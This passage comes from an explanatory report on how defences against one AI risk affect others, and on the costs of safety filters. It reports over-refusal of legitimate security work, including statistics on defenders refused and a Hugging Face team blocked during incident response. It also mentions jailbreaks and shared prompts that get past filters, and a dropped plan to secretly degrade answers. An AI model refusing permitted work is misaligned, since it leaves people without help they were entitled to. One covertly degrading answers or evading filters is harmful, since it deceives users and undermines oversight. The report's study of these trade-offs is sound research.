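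| Fairness | Bias agreement | Share of stereotyped sentences that it agrees with |
| Fairness | Bias query | Share of questions built on a stereotype that it does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | How far its judgement of privacy-sensitive situations differs from people's |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Share of direct requests for private information that it does not refuse |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Share of its responses that give a real person's correct email address |

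The side effect of a defence on a given risk is the relative change in its score:

relative change = (average score after − average score before) / max(average score before, 0.001) × 100%.

For example, Unbias raised the privacy agreement score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.3211 to 0.4358, an increase of 35.7%. The 0.001 in the formula prevents division by zero when a model starts with no measured risk.

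Language models choose words partly at random, so scores vary from run to run. Meng and colleagues ran each pair of models five times, giving both models the same prompts and random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices) within each run. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference between the two models' scores was too large to attribute to chance, given how much the five differences varied. Using a 5% significance threshold, they called a significant rise a conflict, a significant fall a synergy, and anything else inconclusive.

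All five runs use the same trained model, so a significant result means that the difference is larger than randomness in the model's word choice would likely produce. A developer who repeated the training might still get a different side effect.

Each of the 32 models had six non-target risks, which makes 192 comparisons. Meng and colleagues left out 26 in which the original score was at most 0.05 and changed by less than 0.05.

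| Models | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 trained for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 published by others | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) were significant. If the defences had no side effects, about eight would still be significant at a 5% threshold, so chance cannot explain most of the 128. The defences had not simply broken the models either, since accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem-solving, fell by at most 2.4 percentage points among the 18 models trained for the study.

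The evidence that side effects mostly make things worse is weaker. Conflicts only slightly outnumbered synergies in the 18 models trained under matched conditions, and nearly all of the excess conflicts come from the 14 published models. Those vary in their starting models and training settings, and four of them share one starting model, so their 41 conflicts are not independent observations.

Some of the conflicts also depend on counting over-refusal as a risk, although it is usually a loss of usefulness instead. At least eight of the 83 conflicts are rises in the exaggerated safety score, which measures over-refusal, and at least six of the 45 synergies are falls in it.

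### Fairness training and privacy

In the 18 models trained for the study, fairness defences had the worst side effects, with 22 conflicts and eight synergies. Most of the harm was to privacy. Of 17 comparisons between a fairness defence and a privacy risk, 14 were conflicts and two were synergies. In one conflict, Gemma-2-2B did not refuse 2.4% of direct requests for private information before task-vector editing and 26.3% after it.

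In 15 comparisons, privacy defences produced five conflicts and six synergies with fairness. This differs from the effect of fairness defences on privacy, so a developer can't test one direction and assume the other will be the same.

The published models show less of this asymmetry. All 12 privacy scores rose in the four models with fairness defences, and 13 of the 15 fairness scores rose in the five models with privacy defences. Some of the rises in fairness scores were tiny or started near zero. One of the five models, trained with DP-SGD at an ε of 8, also failed to refuse 85.1% of harmful requests, compared with 72.8% for a version trained without DP-SGD.

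Safety defences worsened other risks the least, with nine conflicts and 17 synergies among the 18 models. The choice of measures probably explains part of this, because a defence that makes a model refuse more will lower its misuse, bias query and privacy query scores. With DPO, for instance, the share of requests for private information that Llama-3.1-8B did not refuse fell from 46.2% to 23.2%.

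The side effects of training against a risk cannot be predicted from the target risk alone. NPO and RMU both aim to protect privacy, but on Llama-3.2-1B, NPO raised the misuse score by 35.2% and RMU lowered it by 8.4%. The side effects also varied by model. NPO made Llama-3.2-1B agree with stereotypes 23.0% less often, but made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B agree 4.8% and 13.1% more often.

### Leaks that direct questions miss

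The privacy query test counts how often a model refuses direct requests for private information. The leakage test checks whether a model reveals information it memorised. The model is given the start of a sentence, such as "the email address of [name] is", sometimes after several real names and addresses as examples, and the test checks whether it continues with the right address. The names and addresses come from the Enron emails, a public collection of a failed energy company's correspondence.

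Researchers had published a version of Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, that was trained with Safe Unlearning. Like the original, it refused every direct request for private information. But the share of correct addresses in the extraction test rose from 33.8% to 54.1%, a relative increase of 60.1%. Testing only direct requests would have missed this effect on privacy.

Meng and colleagues found the same disagreement when they applied Safe Unlearning to Llama-3.2-1B, although the changes were much smaller. The share of direct requests that the model did not refuse fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, an apparent synergy, while correct addresses rose from 20.0% to 22.6%.

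Fairness tests can give conflicting results in the same way. The Mistral model still refused every question that relied on a stereotype, but it agreed with 48.8% of stereotyped sentences when asked whether it did, up from 19.1%.

Meng and colleagues ran these tests without filters to study changes inside the model. A company that screens outputs for email addresses might block much of the leak, but the defended model would then depend more heavily on that filter.

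### Comparing a defence with harmless training

Earlier research by Qi and colleagues, which Meng and colleagues cite, found that further training can weaken a model's safety even when the training tasks are harmless. So when training a model against one risk raises another, the defence's purpose might have little to do with the increase.

To check this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a defence had raised another risk and trained the same starting models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They matched the defence training's learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), number of training steps, batch size and general method of updating the weights.

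| Model and defence | Risk measured | Change with the defence | Change with mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, task-vector editing | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Mathematics training lowered the risk in two cases. In the other two, it raised the risk by about 30% as much as the defence had, so part of the side effect in those cases may come from further training in general. Meng and colleagues chose cases where the defence had clearly raised the risk, and they used only mathematics training as a control, so it is unclear how much of the other conflicts harmless training would reproduce.

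Relative changes can also exaggerate small risks. One published model with a privacy defence had a 95.8% rise in misuse, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose only from 2.4% to 4.7%. CrossRiskEval's rule for small scores excludes that comparison from the totals, and the published results include the original scores so readers can judge the other comparisons.

### Adding a second defence

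A company may train its model to refuse harmful requests and later receive a legal demand to remove somebody's personal information. The removal might undo some of the earlier safety training. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses at Odds* with a method called ConflictEval. They used six of the seven defences (all but Safe Unlearning) on a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from one to eight billion parameters.

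They first taught every model facts about invented authors, so that the privacy defences would have known information to remove. They then applied two defences in turn, always against different categories of risk, and measured three things:

- Safety risk was the share of 404 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer. Every request had already succeeded against at least one of the six undefended models, so the rates are higher than ordinary use would give.
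- Privacy risk was how much of the end of an answer about the invented authors the model could still predict correctly.
- Fairness risk was how far a model's preference between stereotyped sentences and their opposites departed from an even split. A model that preferred the stereotype 65% of the time would score 0.3.

Let S₀ be the score for the first defence's target risk in the original model, S₁ the score after the first defence and S₂ the score after both. The Relative Regression Rate is

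RRR = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₀ − S₁).

The rate is the increase in risk caused by the second defence divided by the reduction achieved by the first. A rate of 1 means that the second defence undid all of that reduction, and a negative rate means that it lowered the risk further.

In one example, the smaller Llama model starts with a safety risk of 0.6535, and DPO lowers it by 0.1865 to 0.4670. NPO then removes most of the information about the invented authors but raises the safety risk by 0.0425 to 0.5095. This undoes about 23% of DPO's reduction (a rate of 0.0425/0.1865, or 0.228), although the model is still safer than it was at the start.

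Meng and colleagues tested the 24 ordered pairs of defences against different categories of risk on six models, for a total of 144 sequences. They counted a conflict when the second defence lowered the risk it targeted but raised the risk targeted by the first, and found conflicts in 57 of the 144 sequences.

| First defence protects | Sequences | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 48 | 30 |
| Safety | 48 | 18 |
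| Privacy | 48 | 9 |

Any rise, however small, counts as a conflict here. In the mildest case, the privacy score rose from 0.0309 to 0.0312. In 26 of the 57 conflicts, the second defence undid less than a tenth of the first one's gain.

Privacy gains may have lasted best because the test used facts about invented people. The model would not relearn those facts from later safety or fairness training, whereas stereotypes can appear in any text.

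The most consistent conflict came from applying CAT after a fairness defence. In all 12 such sequences, CAT reversed between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain. In the larger Llama model, Unbias had reduced the fairness risk from 0.3419 to 0.0927, and CAT brought it back up to 0.2730. CAT used a learning rate at least ten times that of any other defence, so the size of its updates, rather than its purpose, may have caused it to overwrite earlier training. The study reports no matched run on harmless data that could separate the two explanations.

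Combining methods can also work unexpectedly well. Safety training with DPO lowered the larger Qwen model's safety risk from 0.6807 to 0.5528. Task-vector editing, intended to reduce stereotyping, then lowered it to 0.1865, a much larger drop.

Each sequence had only one training run, so Meng and colleagues present the 57 conflicts as a description of those runs and do not estimate how often the same sequences would conflict if repeated.

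### The order of two defences

Two defences can conflict when applied in one order but not in the other. On the smaller Llama model, applying RMU after DPO undid 31% of DPO's safety gain. Applying DPO after RMU lowered the privacy risk a little further.

A developer choosing an order needs to know the final risks as well as the regression rate. The table lists the regression rates and final scores for the smaller Llama and Gemma models.

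| Model | Defences, in order | Final safety risk | Final privacy risk | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.6535 | 0.7043 | |
| Llama | DPO, then NPO | 0.5095 | 0.0562 | 0.228 |
| Llama | NPO, then DPO | 0.2591 | 0.0729 | −0.003 |
| Llama | DPO, then RMU | 0.5248 | 0.0657 | 0.310 |
| Llama | RMU, then DPO | 0.5553 | 0.0358 | −0.058 |
| Gemma | None | 0.5685 | 0.9841 | |
| Gemma | DPO, then NPO | 0.5190 | 0.0512 | 0.697 |
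| Gemma | NPO, then DPO | 0.6081 | 0.0306 | 0 |

On Llama, applying NPO before DPO avoids the conflict. Compared with the reverse order, it roughly halves the final safety risk but slightly increases privacy risk. For DPO and RMU, the order that avoids the conflict leaves the model slightly less safe than the order that causes it.

On Gemma, applying NPO and then DPO causes no conflict by ConflictEval's definition, yet the model ends up more likely to give harmful answers than it was with no defence. NPO alone raised the safety risk from 0.5685 to 0.8078, and DPO reversed only part of that increase. The regression rate doesn't reflect this because it measures only the risk that the first defence targeted, which here was privacy. CrossRiskEval would have recorded NPO's effect on safety as a side effect of a single defence, so a developer who adds defences one after another needs both kinds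 of measurement.

### Shared neurons

Meng, Cong and colleagues looked at individual neurons to explain the side effects of a single defence. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that computes a number, called its activation, as the model processes text. If the same neuron influences two risks in opposite directions, training that changes it to reduce one risk could increase the other.

They examined seven combinations of model, defence and non-target risk, in three steps:

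1. For each risk, they chose a word that signals it, such as "Sure" in reply to a harmful request, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to that word's probability. They kept between 0.3% and 2.2% of the neurons they ranked.
2. They took the neurons that appeared on the lists for both risks and raised and lowered each one's activation. In each combination, between 30 and 185 neurons affected the two risks in opposite directions.
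3. They ran the defended model again, but set these neurons to the activations they had in the undefended model.

In the five combinations where the defence had raised the other risk, the third step reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the rise in the signal word's probability. Resetting the same number of comparable neurons chosen at random changed it by less than 4% in either direction. This is good evidence that the neurons reset in the third step contribute to the effect, but the test measures the probability of one word, and in some combinations most of the rise remained.

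In the proposed repair, Conflict-Aware Freezing, the developer first identifies the neurons that affect the two risks in opposite directions. Defence training then leaves the weights attached to those neurons unchanged and adjusts the rest as usual.

| Model and defence | Non-target risk | Undefended | Defended | Defended with freezing | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.3211 | 0.4358 | 0.3957 | 35.0% |
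| Llama-3.2-1B, NPO | Misuse | 0.3712 | 0.5020 | 0.4191 | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.2970 | 0.3551 | 0.3095 | 78.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | 0.3185 | 0.3771 | 0.2621 | 196.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | Bias recognition | 0.5900 | 0.5990 | 0.5900 | 100.0% |

Each defence with freezing had to meet the same standard on its target risk as the ordinary version, and accuracy on MMLU was slightly higher than without freezing. But the developer must know in advance which other risk to guard against, because the method finds neurons for one pair of risks at a time. The published results cover only that one other risk in each case, so the experiment would not have detected a rise in a third risk, which freezing might have caused by pushing the changes into other weights.

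### Opposed directions

ConflictEval explains lost protection in terms of many neurons at once. The activations in one layer of a model can together be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Meng, Chen and colleagues averaged the points for harmful requests and, separately, those for harmless ones, and took the direction from one average to the other as associated with safety risk. They found directions for privacy and fairness in a similar way.

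They then measured how far each defence moved the model along the first risk's direction. If a is the movement that the first defence causes on a given input and b is the movement that the second adds, their measure of compatibility is

sum of (a × b) / sum of a²,

added up over the test inputs and the relevant layers. If the first defence always moved the model four units one way and the second moved it one unit back, the result would be −4/16, or −0.25. A positive number means that the second defence moved the model further in the same direction as the first.

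Across the 11 selected sequences, the measure was negative in the eight where the second defence weakened the first and positive in the three where it did not, so its sign may help to predict whether protection will weaken. Its size was much less informative about how much protection was lost. DPO followed by NPO on the smaller Gemma model lost 70% of the safety gain with a value of only −0.050, while NPO followed by CAT on the larger Qwen model lost under 5% of the privacy gain with a value of −1.322.

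Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention (CTDR) uses these directions to protect the first defence. During the second round of training, it adds a penalty whenever the model moves back along the direction in which the first defence moved it. It does not penalise any other movement, including further movement in the original direction.

| Model | Defences, in order | RRR without CTDR | RRR with CTDR | Share of the second defence's gain kept |
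|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama | DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Smaller Llama | DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Smaller Gemma | DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Larger Gemma | CAT, then NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Larger Qwen | NPO, then CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Larger Qwen | Unbias, then CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

The penalty prevented the loss in all six sequences and barely weakened the second defence. A developer who uses it has to keep example inputs for the first risk, along with the model's activations on them before and after the first defence. The examples in this experiment came from the same datasets as the tests, so it is unclear whether the protection would extend to harmful requests of a different kind. Meng and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

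### Evidence from other groups and a larger model

No other group appears to have published a replication of either study, and neither study tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Several groups have found related effects using other methods.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models of two to eight billion parameters towards less bias or fewer invented facts, among other aims, and measured what else changed. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Steering against invented facts also shifted the models' political answers, from 28% to the left in one model to 25% to the right in another. Side effects can therefore arise without any training. As in CrossRiskEval, they depended on the combination of method, model and target. Siu and colleagues report side effects as absolute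 changes, which avoids the inflated percentages that small starting scores can produce.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one form of bias in a language model often increased another. It applied four bias-reduction methods to ten models and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race.

The evidence from a larger model also concerns only fairness. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after post-training. They asked each version directly whether it agreed with racist associations, such as one between "black" and a revolver. They also tested each version indirectly by having it match the words "black" and "white" with a wallet and a revolver.

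Post-training reduced the rate of biased answers to the direct questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised it from 64.1% to 91.4% on the indirect test, where an unbiased model would score about 50%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model reads "black" and "white" as colours unless the context is clearly about race, so its training against racism doesn't affect the answer. When they replaced those words with names that suggest a person's race, the rate fell to 38.5%.

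The researchers tested the explanation on the eight-billion-parameter version by taking its activations for "black" and "white" from a sentence clearly about race and inserting them while the model did the matching task. The rate of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the bias in place.

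## Filters that screen for several risks, and the legitimate work they block

Because a filter works outside the model, a company can improve it without retraining the model, and adding it can't overwrite earlier training the way a second training defence can. But a filter checks every request, and most requests are harmless, so its main side effect is blocking some harmless ones.

### The path of one request

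Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers on its Claude models. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of rules describing allowed and forbidden content, then generate artificial examples from the rules and train classifiers on them. One classifier screens the input and another screens the output, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models that also reviews how companies filter requests.

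Suppose that somebody asks Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, for help with an experiment on a virus. The request goes through four steps:

1. The input classifier scores the request, along with everything else the model will read, such as files and web search results.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the model starts to answer.
3. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway.
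4. If neither classifier raises an alarm, the user gets the full answer. Otherwise the system blocks the request or reroutes it to a weaker model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four kinds of request that trigger the filters on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1: offensive hacking techniques, biology that could be used for good or harm, some work on building advanced language models, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The same screening system therefore targets both misuse of the model and theft of its abilities.

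### Choosing the threshold

If a classifier scores each request between 0 and 1, the company has to decide what score should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more abuse but stops more legitimate work. The table shows invented figures for 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
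| 0.9 | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 8,000 | 1.2% |

Most alarms are false at all three thresholds because harmful requests are rare. At the middle threshold, the filter blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but about 12 of every 13 requests it blocks are harmless.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of answering a harmful request and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping the request has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and answering it has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping it is therefore cheaper when

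p > C/(C + H).

If a missed attack is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should stop any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Rerouting requests to a weaker model lowers this cut-off, because a user who gets a weaker model's answer loses less than one who gets nothing. If rerouting makes a false alarm a tenth as bad, the cut-off falls to about 0.01%. The company can then justify a much broader filter, provided the weaker model can't do the same harm.

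*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. The filter had a wide "safety margin" of requests that it blocked even though they were very likely harmless. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while Anthropic built a more precise filter.

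*Gandalf the Red* (2025) combines the two goals in a single score,

V = (1 − λ) × Q + λ × R,

where Q is the strength of the defence, R is how well it serves legitimate users and λ is the weight the developer gives to those users. Blocking everything gives perfect security and no usefulness. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1 and that another filter scores 0.9 for security and 0.98 for usefulness. Blocking everything would then be the better choice only for a developer that gave users less than about 9% of the weight.

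### How false alarms add up

A company may run separate filters for hacking, biology, self-harm, private data and prompt injection. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

The share would be between 1%, if all five filters made the same mistakes, and 5%, if their mistakes never overlapped. Adding a filter therefore can't reduce false alarms unless the company loosens or removes another.

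Agents have a harder problem because a single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model and its tools. With a filter that wrongly flags only 0.1% of calls, the chance of at least one interruption in a task with 200 calls is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%.

To interrupt no more than 1% of such tasks, the filter would have to be wrong on at most about one call in 20,000. A person can rephrase a question after a false alarm, but an agent working overnight may stop or leave the job half done.

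In practice, a filter's errors cluster in certain kinds of tasks. An agent that examines malicious software will set off a hacking filter repeatedly, while one that books flights may never do so. For the same average error rate, fewer tasks are interrupted than if errors were independent, but most interruptions affect people in certain kinds of work. Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of extra filters, since a jailbreak that gets past one may get past the others.

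### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Anthropic tested its first Constitutional Classifiers on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. According to *Exstill*, the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to answer requests by 23.7%. Anthropic deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

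Anthropic described the successor system in 2026 and estimates that it needs about 1% more computing. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the company's measurements of its own product, and the two refusal figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one is a rise in all refusals, which could include some correct ones, whereas the later one counts only harmless queries. If errors are independent, even a 0.05% error rate per call would interrupt 9.5% of agent tasks with 200 calls.

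*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) calculates the computing overhead from the number of tokens, or word fragments, that each classifier reads and writes. This measures computation but not how long a user waits.

A company can save computation by running a small, fast classifier on everything and a more demanding one only on what the first one flags. If the first classifier adds 1% to the computation for each request, and passes 5% of requests to a second that adds 25%, the average overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 2.25%. However, the second classifier never examines an attack that the first one misses. OpenAI uses small classifiers in this way to select material for a slower model called Safety Reasoner. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs the slower check in parallel with the answer to avoid delay, so the user may receive harmful text before the check finishes.

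### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes that any attempt to minimise the risk that remains after filtering will make the system less useful or harder to use. According to the paper, the problem should be worst when attackers disguise their requests and when harmless content resembles harmful content, as medical and legal discussions often do.

This is correct for a company that only moves the threshold on an existing classifier. But a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error because it separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. *BioFirewall* (2026) shows how much systems can differ in this respect. It tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often each refused to assess a sequence.

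| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. The difference in toxins refused is within the margin of error. A low refusal rate does not by itself show that a model screens well, since Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. The refusals may come from the models' training as well as from separate filters, so the comparison is between whole systems.

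The same test shows that how testers treat refusals can distort a benchmark. Including refused sequences, rather than excluding them, changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. A tester might exclude them because a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a hazard, but the models refused toxins more often than harmless sequences.

### Rerouting requests from Claude Fable 5

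Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards and is available only to approved users. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters activated in less than 5% of sessions on average and that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had not produced a universal jailbreak (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). The filters could be very broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the system switched to a weaker model when a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?"

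Anthropic has since changed the filters several times. After a jailbreak led the United States to impose export controls, Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new classifier that stopped that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Staff rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

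Some users of Fable 5.1 could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

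These percentages don't give the rate of false alarms. An 85% fall could mean that the share of biology requests stopped went from 10% to 1.5%, or from 90% to 13.5%. The totals also include requests that the filter was right to stop. The launch figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and the filter flags each with an independent probability of 0.25%, it will activate in 4.9% of sessions. Judging whether a narrower filter is as safe would also require the share of harmful requests missed before and after the change.

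By the autumn, Anthropic was routing flagged requests from Fable 5 and 5.1 to other models by subject. Hacking requests went to Opus 4.8, and requests about biology and chemistry went to the newer Opus 5, which the company considers less capable of helping somebody make a biological weapon. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back, and the original request can trigger the filter again because it is still in the conversation.

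Software that calls Fable 5 directly switches models automatically only if its developer has set this up. Otherwise, the program gets a refusal and has to handle it. False alarms can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and model-development filters stop before the model has written anything. It does this to discourage people from probing the filters, and says its false-alarm rates are lowest for these subjects. It doesn't charge for requests that the hacking filter stops at that stage.

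The weaker models also have filters, which Anthropic adjusts to each model's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 answers biology questions under safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, while the more capable Opus 5.5 sends dual-use biology questions to Opus 5. The filters on both models block suspected distillation attempts instead of rerouting them, even though a wrongly flagged user then gets no answer.

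Anthropic originally planned to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be developing rival language models. Critics objected that academic researchers then couldn't trust their measurements of the model. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic gave up the secrecy within days and began to reroute such requests openly.

Even an open system leaves customers relying on a filter they don't run. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), a Forrester analysis for corporate clients, points out that Anthropic alone decides what the filter covers and how sensitive it is. Forrester also expected security teams to start sharing prompts that avoid the filter so they could do their work. If that happens, false alarms on legitimate users will help spread jailbreaks.

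### Security workers refused help

People who defend computer systems handle the same malicious code and use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts, all with a legitimate purpose, from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and counted answers too vague to act on as refusals.

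| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Without such a claim | 11.6% |
| About system hardening (closing weak points before an attack) | 43.8% |
| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About reading system logs | 0% |

Students who stated their authorisation might have been asking for more sensitive help, which would explain some of the difference. To check this, Campbell and colleagues resubmitted the prompts without the claims. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claims themselves probably contributed to the refusals. The team suggests that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pose as security researchers.

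The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, is for prompts that contained both an offensive term and a claim of authorisation. The published percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts, so this figure means little. Because the dataset contains no requests from attackers, it can't show how much harm the refusals prevented. The refusals came from the training of 2024 models, so the study is only indirect evidence about the separate filters of 2026.

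Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests.

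The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that they estimate would usually take days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the log away from any outside provider. Hugging Face does not report how long the blocked requests delayed the team, and it explicitly declines to treat the case as an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Still, this was a real conflict, because filters meant to stop attacks hindered people who were responding to one.

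Because filters like Anthropic's also check files and web pages, an outsider could plant alarming text there to interrupt a legitimate user's work.

A low average rate of false alarms can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 6% of requests from a group that makes up 5% of users, and 0.2% of requests from everyone else. If all users send the same number of requests, the average is only 0.49%, even though the group's rate is 30 times that of other users. The group could be an occupation, such as biologists, or people who write in a particular dialect. The average rates for Constitutional Classifiers can't show whether such a gap exists, so a developer would need to measure false alarms separately for each group.

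### Verified access as a remedy

A filter can't tell an incident responder from an attacker if both send the same text, but the provider can learn more about who is asking. In terms of probability,

odds after reading the request = odds before reading it × strength of the evidence in the text.

Suppose harmful requests about hacking are 50 times as likely as harmless ones to contain a certain piece of code. If one in 1,000 such requests from the public is harmful, a request with the code has a 4.8% chance of being harmful. If the rate among vetted professionals is one in 100,000, the chance is only 0.05%, and the provider can reasonably let the request through. Typing "I'm on the blue team" doesn't change the odds much because an attacker can type it too, but a checked identity is harder to fake.

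OpenAI's programme for this is Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. In August 2026 the company introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, many of whom had been meeting high refusal rates on leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic first gave its Mythos models to about 50 organisations, then to about 200. It chose most of them because it estimated that a major attack on them could affect more than 100 million people. In October it opened Mythos to a wider group through its *Cyber Verification Program*.

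| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several models, but normally not on the most capable, such as GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the most capable models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of vulnerabilities |
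| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

Some restrictions remain in every tier. For example, Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data, and warns approved users that filters may still block permitted work. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until both an administrator and the user turn them on, so a company can limit them to the staff and projects that need them.

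To get Daybreak Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid account, pass an identity check and protect the account with a physical security key. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For Red Team Access they also need background checks and evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. The account-security rules address a risk that verified access creates, since a thief who takes over an approved account also gets its weaker filters.

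The remedy for over-refusal therefore reduces users' privacy. Someone who only wants fewer false alarms has to give the provider identity documents and details of their security work, and Anthropic normally also requires participants to let it retain their conversations.

It also excludes some legitimate defenders. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and independent researchers can't apply for either company's test-attack tiers. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been in business for at least a year to qualify for Anthropic's. Under rules it published in October, Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment, including whether anyone could force the organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Each rule has a security reason, but together they make access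 depend partly on a person's country, age and employer.

A wrongly rejected applicant may struggle to correct the mistake. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals in August, but by November it offered some applicants another attempt. It had also removed access from some Daybreak Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, and they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

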